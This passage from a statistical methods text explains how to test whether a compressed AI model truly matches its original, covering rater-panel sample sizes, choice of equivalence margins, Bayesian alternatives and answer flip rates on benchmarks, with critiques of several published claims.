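Lakens writes that equivalence tests need only slightly larger samples than ordinary tests, while Christensen estimates that they need at least four times as many observations. Both can be right, because the sample size depends on the margin, the largest difference that doesn't matter. Ruling out a difference of 0.25 points takes 35 raters, and detecting one takes 32 by the same kind of approximation. But the margin is usually smaller than the difference a study would try to detect. Halving it to 0.125 raises the requirement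 to 138 raters, more than four times the 32.

All these figures assume that compression does no harm at all, which is optimistic. If there is a true difference δ, only the distance between it and the margin is left to absorb the sampling error:

n ≈ [z(1 − α) + z(1 − β)]² × variance / (m − |δ|)²

The formula now uses β because nearly all the failures occur on the side where the true difference lies. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) gives the same explanation. The table shows the number of raters needed for 80% power with an SD of 0.5 and a margin of 0.25, before the small-sample correction.

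| True loss | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 39 |
| 0.10 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.15 | 155 | 155 |
| 0.20 | 619 | 619 |

A true loss of 0.20 points is within the margin, so the models are equivalent by the developer's definition, but an equivalence test needs more than 600 raters to show it. Once the true loss is 0.1 points, a non-inferiority test no longer reduces the number of raters needed. It helps most when the compressed model is better. If the true preference for the compressed model is 0.1 points, 13 raters are enough to show non-inferiority, while showing equivalence still takes 69.

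In Shieh's exact calculations for two separate groups, the required sample size grows similarly. With a margin of 0.22 and an SD of 0.20, each group needs 15 people if the averages are equal and 34 if they differ by 0.1. For panels this small, exact calculations are safer than the formulas above.

### The smallest margin a panel can certify

With few raters, the 90% interval may be wider than the range from −m to +m, and then no observed difference can show equivalence. Even if the observed difference is exactly zero, the interval extends t × SD / √n on either side, so the test cannot show equivalence for any margin smaller than that. The table gives this limit in SDs of the paired differences, and in points for an SD of 0.5.

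| Raters | Smallest margin, in SDs | Smallest margin if the SD is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

If the raters' differences have an SD of 0.5, a panel of three cannot rule out a loss of 0.8 points even if its average shows no loss. Fifteen raters could barely show equivalence within a margin of 0.25 points, and only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero. Both figures assume the luckiest outcome, so a developer should not plan a study around them. A study needs 36 raters to have 80% power to show equivalence within the 0.25-point margin.

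A panel can do better if its raters happen to agree unusually closely, as in the running example, where the SD was 0.07, but a developer cannot count on that. If the true SD is 0.5 and the models are exactly equal, five raters have only about a 2% chance of showing equivalence within 0.25 points. With ten raters, the chance is still below 10%.

Readers can use these limits to check a published claim. From the number of raters and the SD of their paired differences, they can calculate the smallest margin the panel could have supported. If that margin is larger than any loss users would tolerate, no result from that panel could have justified the claim that the compressed model "matches" the original.

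### Bayesian alternatives

TOST gives a yes or no at a fixed error rate. It does not give the probability that the models are equivalent, which many developers want to know. Bayesian methods give that probability, but they require a prior, a statement of how probable each possible difference was before the ratings came in.

One method uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the same range from −m to +m. The analyst combines the prior with the ratings, then either calculates the probability that the true difference lies in the region or checks whether a credible interval fits inside it. With a flat prior, which favours no value over another, the probability that the difference is within 0.25 points is 65% for the second panel and 9% for the running example. The loss in the running example is therefore probably larger than 0.25 points, which was not clear from the failed TOST. With this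 prior, the 90% credible interval is the same as the 90% CI, so requiring it to fit inside the region leads to the same decisions as TOST.

The other common tool is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the ratings are under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds of equivalence by the Bayes factor gives the odds after the ratings. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows that the two methods are closely related and uses this relationship to compute Bayes factors with standard Bayesian software. The software package *baymedr* (2019) calculates them for equivalence and non-inferiority designs.

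Both depend on the prior, and strongly so when the panel is small. The table shows a reanalysis of the second panel under three bell-shaped priors centred on zero, treating the SE as known.

| SD of the prior, in points | Probability of equivalence before | Probability of equivalence after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 72% | 10 |

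With the narrowest prior, the developer was almost certain of equivalence before the test, and the five raters added almost no evidence. The widest prior produces the largest Bayes factor because it treats losses and gains of a point or more as likely, and the ratings are evidence against changes that large. But they provide little evidence about whether the loss is 0.2 or 0.4 points. A developer who reports a Bayes factor of 10 without describing the prior could therefore make a very weak panel look convincing.

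Switching to Bayesian methods does not make a small panel more informative. *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, a 2021 reply to a paper that compared these methods, reports simulations in which Bayes factors, the ROPE method and frequentist equivalence tests led to almost identical decisions once their thresholds were set to give the same error rates. A prior is mainly useful because it can add evidence from outside the panel, such as losses measured on similar models. Lakens suggests reporting Bayesian and frequentist results side by side, since Bayesian results describe how much to believe and frequentist methods control how often the conclusions are wrong.

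### Objections and replies

Statisticians have objected that TOST too rarely shows equivalence when the data are noisy. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, point out that its chance of showing equivalence falls towards zero as the noise increases, even if the true difference is zero, as in the five-rater example, where the chance was 2%. Their alternative test keeps the 5% error rate, always has at least a 5% chance of showing equivalence when the models are equivalent, and is never less powerful than TOST. At one noise level it was almost twice as powerful.

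The alternative gains this power by accepting some results that fail TOST because they are too imprecise. Schuirmann had already criticised an earlier test of this type, by Hauck and Anderson, whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If those are 0.44 and 0.40, the study has ruled out neither a large loss nor a large gain, yet the test's p-value is 0.04, which counts as showing equivalence. He argued that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

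Brown and colleagues reply that they looked for a fundamental argument against accepting very imprecise results and found none. For readers who remain uneasy, they offer versions of their test that exclude the most extreme cases. The dispute has little practical importance, because they report that the gain in power over TOST is negligible when a study has more than 80% power. Where their test was almost twice as powerful, TOST succeeds only about one time in seven, so their test would still usually fail. Their construction also needs at least six raters at the 5% level. A developer who wants to persuade sceptical readers is better off recruiting more raters.

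A developer can pass an equivalence test by choosing a wide margin, but readers can at least see the margin. Lakens asks authors who claim equivalence in an abstract to state the bounds there too, and readers who have the interval can apply a stricter margin themselves. A developer who relies on overlapping error bars also tolerates some difference, but its size depends on how noisy the ratings are, and the developer doesn't have to state it.

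The most serious problem, which TOST cannot fix, is that inattentive raters can make different models look equivalent. Suppose the compressed model is worse by 0.4 points, but half the raters click at random. Those raters' score differences average zero, so the panel's expected difference is only 0.2 points, and with enough raters the developer will usually pass a test for equivalence within 0.25 points. Lakens describes this as an inherent asymmetry between demonstrating an effect and demonstrating its absence, because a badly run study can easily hide a difference. A developer can guard against it by including a deliberately degraded version of the model, much as Chao and colleagues included a cruder method, and checking that the raters score it clearly lower.

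## How large a difference may be and still count as a match

The choice of margin often determines whether an equivalence test passes. The running example passes with a margin of 0.5 points and fails with one of 0.25. Without a margin, the claim that a model "matches the original" can't be tested, because it can cover almost any loss.

A developer can base the margin on what difference people notice, what difference affects users, how far the original outperforms a weaker alternative, or how much loss in quality the cost saving justifies. These approaches give very different margins on the same five-point scale.

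### The smallest difference people notice

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a given share of people can detect. Researchers choose that share by convention, and the margin for counting two models as a match depends heavily on their choice.

Katsigiannis, Scovell and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting MOS scores, when can users see a difference?*, showed 91 people 210 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene taken with two cameras, and participants picked the photograph of higher quality. Every photograph already had a MOS from an earlier study, so the researchers could fit a curve relating the gap in MOS to the share of people who picked the higher-scoring photograph. The gap had to be 0.34 points for 70% of people to pick it, 0.47 for 75%, and 0.61 for 80%.

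People who see no difference still guess correctly half the time, so we would expect 75% correct answers if half the viewers saw the difference and the rest guessed. A margin of 0.47 therefore allows a loss that about half of viewers would notice. At a gap of 0.25, the smallest in the study, the fitted curve gives 66%, which we would expect if about a third of viewers noticed.

*Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?* (Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues, 2026) supports a stricter standard. Twenty people rated videos compressed to the point where 75% of viewers saw no difference from a nearly lossless copy. On the rating scale, 5 means the damage is imperceptible and 4 means it is perceptible but not annoying. If a quarter of viewers answer 4 and the rest answer 5, the average is 4.75. The measured average was 4.79, after an adjustment that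 set the reference video's score to 5. A developer who wants no more than about a quarter of viewers to notice a difference should therefore allow a loss of about 0.2 points.

Neither figure necessarily applies to a compressed generative model, because photographs from different cameras also differ in colour and framing, and a scale of visible damage does not measure overall quality.

Equipment also affects what people notice. In *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test for Crowdsourcing*, Naderi and Möller (2020) tested how far the ratio of speech to noise had to fall before listeners could reliably tell. The average was 9.3 decibels with the listeners' own headphones and 12.4 with a loudspeaker. A developer who tests a voice model through loudspeakers could set a margin too generous for customers who wear headphones.

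### Harm, baselines and savings

People may notice a change without minding it, so a developer may prefer to base the margin on what loss would harm users or change what they do. If compression lowers a share q of the outputs by one category, the average falls by q points. A developer who could accept one output in ten slipping from "good" to "fair" would set the margin at 0.1. Rare, serious faults need a separate limit because they lower the average very little. If one output in a hundred falls from 5 to 1, the average drops by only 0.04.

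Drug regulators use a method based on a weaker baseline. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) is guidance for companies that want to show a drug works by comparing it with an existing drug, usually because they cannot use a placebo. The company first makes a cautious estimate, called M1, of how much better the existing drug is than a placebo. It then sets a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept.

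Suppose an original voice model scores 0.8 points higher than the developer's previous product, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.0. The cautious estimate of the improvement is 0.6 points. If the compressed model must keep at least half of that, the margin is 0.3 points.

The baseline has to be something users might reasonably have accepted. In the test by Kawamura and colleagues, the original scored 3.75 and the small 32-bit model scored 1.20. With a margin of half that gap, about 1.3 points, even the 1.18-point loss from quantizing the vocoder to 4 bits would count as a match.

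Finally, the developer can weigh the drop in ratings against the saving. Suppose the developer estimates from earlier product tests that each 0.1-point drop costs 0.5% of revenue, and that compression would save 3% of revenue. The developer would then break even at a drop of 0.6 points. This margin can support the claim that the compressed model is worth using, but it is a poor basis for saying that it matches the original, because about 80% of people in the photograph study picked the better picture at a gap of that size.

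The table applies these margins to the running example. The last column gives the number of raters needed for 80% power to show equivalence, before the small-sample correction. It assumes that the models are truly equal and that the paired differences have an SD of 0.5.

| Ground for the margin | Margin | Does the running example pass? | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output in ten may drop a category | 0.10 | No | 215 |
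| About a quarter of people notice | 0.20 | No | 54 |
| Keep half the advantage over the old product | 0.30 | No | 24 |
| 75% pick the better output | 0.47 | Yes | 10 |
| The saving covers the lost revenue | 0.60 | Yes | 6 |

The wider margins also need far fewer ratings to test, which gives the developer a reason to prefer them. Readers therefore need to know the justification for a margin as well as its size.

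### Margins in units of SD

A developer who does not know how much a rating point matters may set the margin in SDs of the paired differences, for example at half an SD. This makes the allowed loss depend on how noisy the ratings are. The margin would be 0.25 points if careful raters produced an SD of 0.5, but 0.5 points if careless raters produced an SD of 1.0.

The developer needs about 35 raters in both cases, because the required sample size depends only on the ratio of the SD to the margin, and that ratio stays the same. Noisier ratings normally make equivalence harder to show, but here they double the loss that counts as a match. If the margin must first be defined in SD units, the developer can take the SD from an earlier study, convert the margin to points and fix it before collecting new ratings.

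### The 0.1-point threshold in TTS-Guard

In *TTS-Guard*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged a small loss in speech quality against a stated threshold. Their paper is about protecting text-to-speech systems from theft rather than compressing them. Many of these systems imitate a voice from a short recording. The owner of a system adds a faint disturbance to such a recording, chosen so that the owner's model, or a copy of it, produces speech closer to a different, preselected voice. If the owner suspects that another service uses a stolen copy, they can test it with the recording. Yue and colleagues wanted to show that the disturbance does not make the speech sound less natural.

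Yue and colleagues describe a panel of 20 listeners who rated 30 utterances per condition from each of five systems, with at least eight listeners per clip. The average score was 3.91 without the disturbance and 3.87 with it. Individual systems lost between 0.03 and 0.05 points. They call the average loss of 0.04 "well below" a just noticeable difference of 0.1, which they describe as commonly cited for this kind of test.

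They credit the 0.1 to a 2021 article that compares laboratory and crowdsourced speech tests, but that article does not propose 0.1 as a noticeable difference. The closest figure in it is 0.6 points, the difference in score between the two clips in each of four pairs used to check that online workers could hear properly. The researchers based this figure on a laboratory experiment by Naderi and Möller, whose thresholds are in decibels, not rating points.

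The citation for the 0.1 threshold is weak, but the threshold is as strict as any in the table above. The bigger problem is that Yue and colleagues compared only the average loss with it. They give an interval of roughly ±0.1 for each condition but none for the paired difference. They state the threshold in the caption to the results and do not say whether they chose it in advance. They found no significant difference for any system and read this as confirmation, but their tests cannot rule out a loss of 0.1.

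The reported p-values allow a rough check. The smallest, 0.087, is for YourTTS, a system that lost 0.05 points. If that p-value is uncorrected, it implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a 90% interval for the difference from about −0.10 to 0.00, so the lower end is almost exactly at the threshold. CosyVoice 2 lost the same amount with a larger p-value, so its interval probably extends at least as far. The published figures therefore can't settle whether either system would pass a proper test against 0.1.

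A margin of 0.25 would make the conclusion much safer, because the interval for either system would extend only to about −0.17 even if the scores with and without the disturbance were unrelated and pairing gave no extra precision. However, the same five scores for disturbed speech also appear in the paper's main results labelled NISQA, a program that predicts listeners' ratings. Readers cannot tell whether people or the program produced them, which matters more than the choice of margin.

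### Checking that raters would notice a loss

Even a well-chosen margin does not help if the raters cannot perceive the damage. Drug trials have the same problem, because for some diseases, drugs that are known to work do not always beat a placebo. If a new drug and an old one do equally well in such a trial, both may have worked or neither may have.

The international guideline ICH E10, on choosing a control group, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. Where it is ethical, a company can find out whether its trial has this ability by giving a third group a placebo. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tells companies to read its draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence together with ICH E10.

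The video study by Zhu and colleagues shows how insensitive a rating test can be. The researchers chose the first level of compression so that about a quarter of viewers would see a difference. Yet with 20 raters, the scores differed significantly from the reference for only 10.71% of the videos. A streaming company that treated non-significance as a match would have approved nearly 90% of them. The study used a one-way analysis of variance, which does not pair scores by viewer, so a paired analysis might have detected more differences.

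A rater panel's equivalent of a placebo group is a version of the model that the developer knows to be worse. It should be worse by about the margin or slightly more. The panel in *TTS-Guard* heard deliberately degraded clips, but the noise in them was ten times as powerful as the speech. Listeners who notice that much noise may still miss a loss of 0.1 points. Because of range-equalizing bias, a terrible clip can also push the scores of the good ones closer together.

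A developer could make a milder control by quantizing the model more heavily and measuring the loss in a larger test. If the control loses 0.5 points in that test but only 0.25 with the new panel, the panel is probably understating the compressed model's loss too. The developer should then treat the study as inconclusive, even if the compressed model passes the equivalence test.

Researchers can also check individual raters. Naderi and Möller gave online workers four pairs of clips with a known difference in noise. For each pair, workers could choose either clip or say that they heard no difference. The strictest rule used a difference of 6 decibels and required at least three correct answers. The MOS from sessions that passed correlated at 0.98 with laboratory scores, compared with 0.92 for sessions that failed, but 61% of sessions failed. For general use, Naderi and Möller recommend a lenient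 rule that uses a difference of 10 decibels and requires one correct answer. Only 15% of sessions failed it.

The lenient rule is meant to catch noisy rooms and poor equipment, and it is a weak check on attention. A worker who picks among the three answers at random has about an 80% chance of getting at least one of four right and an 11% chance of getting at least three right. A developer worried about careless raters needs the stricter rule or additional checks.

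### Losses that add up

Developers often compress a model in stages and may test each version against the one before. If each test allows a loss of up to 0.25 points, a model that started at 4.0 ("good") could pass four tests and end at 3.0 ("fair"). Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. Each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with, which was itself slightly worse than an earlier drug.

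Zhu and colleagues' videos had two levels of compression. At each level, 75% of viewers saw no difference from the previous version, but the average score fell from 5 to 4.79 and then to 4.51.

| Comparison | Videos with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Reference and first level | 10.71% |
| First and second level | 7.14% |
| Reference and second level | 38.40% |

Testing each level only against the previous one would have missed most of the differences that appeared in a direct comparison with the reference.

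The developer should therefore compare every new version with the first original. The current panel has to rate the original again, so the developer must keep that model or at least a large set of its outputs.

Dividing the total margin among the steps would also work in principle, but splitting 0.25 points among four steps leaves 0.0625 for each, which raises the number of raters needed to show equivalence from 35 to 549 per step. A direct comparison with the original needs far fewer raters.

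### Are margins arbitrary?

A critic may object that no formula yields the right margin, so an equivalence test only makes a developer's opinion look scientific. Experience with drug trials partly supports this objection. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that companies found the definition of M2 in the FDA's 2010 draft vague and subjective, and that the final version did not redefine the term.

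Regulators have also disagreed about how large the margin should be. In the 1990s, US practice allowed a margin of 20 percentage points when the better of two antibiotics worked in 70% to 79% of patients. A 1997 European guideline proposed 10 points, or less where success rates were very high.

Setting a margin requires judgment, but a developer who relies on a non-significant difference also tolerates some loss. For the earlier panel of five raters with an SD of 0.5, that was an average loss of up to 0.62 points, and nobody chose that limit by considering how such a loss would affect users.

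Readers who have the interval can apply a stricter margin themselves, but they can do less to correct for a margin chosen after the results are known. A developer who has seen that the running example's 90% interval ends at a loss of 0.37 points could pick a margin of 0.4 and justify it afterwards. Under the statistical guideline ICH E9, drug companies should therefore specify the margin in the trial protocol.

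### The order of decisions in a sound study

Suppose a developer wants to claim that listeners find a compressed voice model as natural as the original. The decisions are best made in this order:

1. Set the margin, in points, and write down the ground for it. For this claim, the ground should be what listeners notice or mind, not what the company saves. The example uses 0.25.

2. Choose one primary outcome, such as the average paired difference in naturalness. A developer who measures naturalness, clarity and warmth and reports whichever passes has three chances of a false claim.

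3. Run a pilot to estimate the SD of the paired differences. Ten raters might give an SD of 0.5, but the true value could easily be higher. A cautious developer can plan with the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, which is about 0.65.

4. Calculate the sample size. Planning with an SD of 0.65 instead of 0.5 raises the requirement from 35 raters to 58, and allowing for a small true loss raises it further.

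5. Hide which model produced each clip and randomise the order. Cooper and colleagues also warn that differences in volume affect judgments of naturalness, and that a different speaker's voice can change ratings for reasons unrelated to the model. Both models should use the same voice at the same volume.

6. Add a control version with a known, modest loss, and decide how clearly raters must detect it for the study to count.

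7. Write the analysis plan before collecting the main ratings. It should state how the interval allows for differences between raters and prompts, which raters to exclude, and what to conclude if the control fails. It is safest to write the code at this stage too and try it on the pilot data.

8. Release every individual rating, with anonymous codes for the rater and the prompt, the model version and the order of presentation. Other people can then calculate the paired differences, apply their own margin and check whether a few raters or prompts account for the result.

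## When average scores agree but the outputs differ

Even when an equivalence test shows that two models' average scores differ by less than the margin, the compressed model may do worse than the original on some prompts and better on others. Concluding that it can replace the original therefore also requires evidence about individual outputs.

In the earlier example of raters and prompts, the true difference between the models varied from prompt to prompt with an SD of 0.4 points. If those differences follow a bell curve and average exactly zero, the compressed model scores more than half a point lower than the original on about 11% of prompts and more than half a point higher on another 11%. A large enough study would still show that the two models' average scores are equivalent.

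Most research on this problem uses benchmarks, where each answer is right or wrong and changes are easy to count.

### How flips cancel out

Suppose an original model and its compressed version answer the same 1,000 questions. The numbers are invented.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 60 | 240 |

Both models score 70% on 1,000 questions, but on 120 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The share of such questions, 12%, is called the flip rate. Accuracy doesn't change because the compressed model is right on 60 of the 120 and the original is right on the other 60.

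Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced a measure of how compression changes a model's outputs: the share of answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored the weights at 8 bits, had a negligible number of flips. The count leaves out wrong answers that change to a different wrong answer. Including those on multiple-choice tasks would raise it by 20% to 40%.

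Compression corrects nearly as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones, even though a changed right answer always becomes wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option question has only one right option among the three it could move to. Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by how close the model's decisions are. When Llama2-7b chat answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its first choice led its second by an average of 0.715 in probability when it was right and 0.493 when it was wrong. Rounding errors mostly change close decisions, so wrong answers change more often.

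In one 4-bit version of this model, 12.8% of the right answers and 19.9% of the wrong ones changed. If the original gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the compressed model gets 64 of those wrong and changes about 100 of the wrong answers. If half of those 100 become right, accuracy falls by 1.4 points while 11.4% of answers switch between right and wrong. If only a third become right, accuracy falls by 3.1 points. The gains therefore offset much of the loss, but often not all of it.

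Equal accuracy puts only a loose limit on the flip rate. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the flip rate can be anywhere from 80% down to zero.

### Flips in public test results

Singh collected published answer-by-answer results for 1,707 comparisons, each between one compressed model and its original on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet 128 of these had flips. In the most extreme case, a model answering 198 geography questions lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others, so more than a third of its results flipped with no change in the score.

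Newer compressed models flip fewer answers. The median flip rate was 13.7% for volunteer-made compressed versions of models from around 2023, and 4.8% for one company's compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The median accuracy change fell by about the same factor, so the ratio of flip rate to accuracy change stayed near five. Neither group is a random sample of compressed models.

The ratio also depends on the size of the test. If gains and losses are equally likely and 12% of answers flip, chance alone typically changes accuracy by about 1.7 points on 198 questions (a ratio of about 7), but by only 0.2 points on 10,000 (a ratio of about 50). The five-to-one ratio therefore describes the published tests and is not a reliable way to estimate flips from a change in accuracy.

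Differences can cancel out even more between two compressed versions of the same model. Singh compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use sample text to decide how to round the weights. On a set of school maths problems, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 points apart on average, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. Changing only the sample text reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and task. A developer who compresses a model once with each method and keeps the higher scorer may be choosing largely by luck.

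### Flips without compression

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) dispute that flips show damage. They ran an uncompressed model, Llama 3.1 8B, under different conditions on about 25,000 questions. Answers flipped even when they just reran it, because computers round intermediate results and the order of the calculations can vary. The table compares these flips with those caused by quantization.

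| Change | Flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Same model, different type of processor | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit weights and intermediate values | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit attention calculations | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

The two 8-bit versions have nearly the same flip rate, but only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on flips, such as 5%, would wrongly reject the harmless version. They add that a flip rate has no principled value to be tested against, whereas a test for lost accuracy can start from the hypothesis that gains and losses are equally likely.

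That is a good argument against using flips to measure lost quality. But Dutta and colleagues are asking whether the compressed model behaves like the original, which is the usual aim of compression. The harmless 8-bit version flipped at least three times as many answers as a change of hardware or software did. A company that had checked the original's answers to its standard questions would need to check the compressed model's answers too, although it could expect about the same number to be right.

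A flip rate is most useful when compared with the rate for the unchanged model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and changes of software or batch. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), changing only the software altered 0.83% of a 4-billion-parameter model's top choices in a sample of 1,200, and changing only the precision to 8 bits also altered 0.83%. Over the full set of 307,900 decisions, the accuracy of three models changed by at most 0.018 percentage points at 8 bits, or about 55 decisions, even though 948 to 1,240 decisions flipped in each direction between correct and incorrect.

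Differences in how a test is run can also look like effects of compression. Rababah and colleagues report that the language model Vicuna-7B and its 6-bit version both scored 52% on a two-choice task, but were both right on only 29.4% of questions. That implies a flip rate of 45%. Two models guessing at random would have a flip rate of 50%, so both may have been close to guessing.

Rababah and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% on science questions at 8 bits, then stayed at about 64.5% at 4 bits. Rounding should do more damage at 4 bits than at 8, so the drop more likely comes from a difference in software or scoring between the original and all the quantized versions. They also overstate one flip rate as 31.8%, which covers every question except the 68.2% both models got right, and so includes questions both got wrong. The models scored 80.8% and 71.0%, so the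 flip rate is (80.8 − 68.2) + (71.0 − 68.2) = 15.4%.

Rater panels can measure the same kind of baseline. For some of the prompts, the developer generates two outputs from the original model and mixes these pairs in with the original-compressed pairs. If raters report a clear difference in 30% of the original-compressed pairs and 28% of the original-original pairs, most of the differences they notice come from the original's own variation. Showing that the two rates match would require a separate equivalence test.

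### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. The test considers only the flips. If compression did no harm, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting at least as many losses as the study observed.

Suppose a compressed model loses 60 right answers and gains 40 on a test of 1,000 questions, a net loss of 2 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of at least 60 losses among the 100 changed answers would be 0.028. If the model instead loses 30 and gains 10, the net loss is the same, but the chance of at least 30 losses among the 40 changed answers would be 0.001. The same net loss is easier to distinguish from chance when fewer answers change.

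In their experiments, the loss of 0.79 points from 8-bit attention had a p-value of 0.00002, which is strong evidence of a real loss. They also report detecting a loss of about 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but that evidence is weaker. They ran three tests on each model and counted a loss as significant if any p-value was below 0.05. The smallest p-value for this model was 0.025, which is above the 0.017 threshold that corrects for running three tests.

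The same data can be used to test for a loss and to test for equivalence, but failing to detect a loss does not establish equivalence. The accuracy change of −0.79 points has a standard error of 0.19, so its 90% interval runs from −1.10 to −0.48. This model is measurably worse than the original but equivalent to it within a margin of 2 points. For the harmless 8-bit version, the interval runs from about −0.27 to +0.35, so its average accuracy is equivalent to the original's within half a point, even though 8.7% of its answers flipped.

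*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports an interval for one 4-billion-parameter model that rules out a loss of more than 1.3 points from 4-bit quantization but allows a gain of up to 17.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, this shows that the 4-bit version is non-inferior to the original, but not that it is equivalent.

### An audit of published claims

Few developers report enough for readers to run such tests. Singh audited claims in research papers, model descriptions and software companies' documents that compressed models were equivalent to their originals. Of the 16 eligible claims, none had a margin set in advance, and none came with the individual answers for the tasks in question. Ten used only words such as "negligible".

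By Singh's estimate, ten of the eleven claims that reported enough information to check were based on enough questions for an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. These claims concern benchmark accuracy, often measured on more than 10,000 questions, so the audit doesn't show whether rater panels are large enough.

Singh's table of required sample sizes gives equivalence tests about 60% power, not the stated 80%, because it uses a multiplier that suits only a one-sided test. Each flip counts as +1 or −1 and every other question as 0, so if the two models are equally accurate, the variance of the paired difference equals the flip rate. The typical flip rate on MMLU was 14.0%. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates

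n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,164

For 80% power in a two-sided equivalence test, 1.282 replaces 0.842:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,998

The original figures are correct for non-inferiority. Singh also writes that detecting a difference takes more questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin, but under the correct formula, certifying equivalence takes more.

| Aim, with 80% power | Multipliers | MMLU questions needed |
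|---|---|---|
| Show non-inferiority within 2 points | 1.645 and 0.842 | 2,164 |
| Detect a true difference of 2 points | 1.960 and 0.842 | 2,748 |
| Show equivalence within 2 points | 1.645 and 1.282 | 2,998 |

The correction multiplies every figure in the table by 1.385 but hardly affects the audit. The ten claims still have enough questions, provided the models are truly equal. The remaining claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, is based on 1,838 questions. Singh found that this would be enough if its flip rate was at the low end of the range for similar models. After the correction, even that flip rate would require 1,889 questions, slightly more than the paper used.

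A rater panel provides much weaker evidence. Suppose raters judge both outputs in each of 150 pairs as acceptable or not, the verdicts are independent across pairs, and the two outputs get different verdicts in 14% of pairs. Even if gains and losses cancel exactly, the 90% interval for the difference in acceptance rates extends 5 points on either side of zero, so the panel cannot show equivalence within any smaller margin.

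For scores on a scale, Singh proposes replacing the flip rate with the variance of the paired differences, which gives a formula like the one for rater panels. The extension is untested, and Singh did not measure that variance for any type of rating.

### Definitions of "lossless"

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) proposes two definitions of how closely a compressed model must match its original, one for scores and one for outputs.

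A compressed model is "task-lossless" if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original's run-to-run variation. In practice, the requirement is to keep at least 99% of the original's accuracy on average across several benchmarks. This average can hide a larger loss on one of them. A version of Llama-3.3-70B compressed to an average of 3.59 bits per weight met the target by keeping 99.1% overall, but its score on the difficult benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 70.8% to 68.3%.

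"Distribution-lossless" is stricter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Helcig and colleagues measure how much the two models' probabilities overlap. If the original gives "good" 70% and "fine" 30%, and the compressed model gives them 65% and 35%, the overlap is 0.65 + 0.30 = 0.95. They average this over many positions in a text and generally require at least 0.99, though they accept 0.985 for some models.

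With an overlap of 0.99, the two models could choose the same token at most 99% of the time. If they matched at that rate independently at every position, they would write an identical 200-token answer only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Many of the differences may be harmless. Helcig and colleagues had a compressed model predict each next token of the original's answers to 15 prompts. Its first choice differed for 1.9% of the tokens. They describe the changes as minor and stylistic, with no factual errors, but 15 prompts are too few to show that factual errors are rare.

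Accuracy scores also didn't show a change in the length of the model's reasoning. On the maths problems, the task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B used 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. The distribution-lossless version, which meets the stricter definition, showed no significant increase.

Neither definition involves raters. A developer who calls a model "lossless" by either definition has evidence about benchmark scores or token probabilities, but would still need a panel to support the claim that people find its outputs as good as the original's.

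### When raters and automatic scores disagree

In the multilingual study by Marchisio and colleagues, raters reported far larger losses than automatic tests measured. However, the raters judged answers to realistic prompts, which the automatic tests did not use, so some of the gap may come from the prompts rather than from raters noticing faults that the tests missed.

Dutta and colleagues also tested longer answers by giving the models 80 two-part conversational tasks and having GPT-4 score the responses. Compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than their originals, even when benchmark accuracy was similar. Because the judge was a language model, this does not show how large the loss would seem to people.

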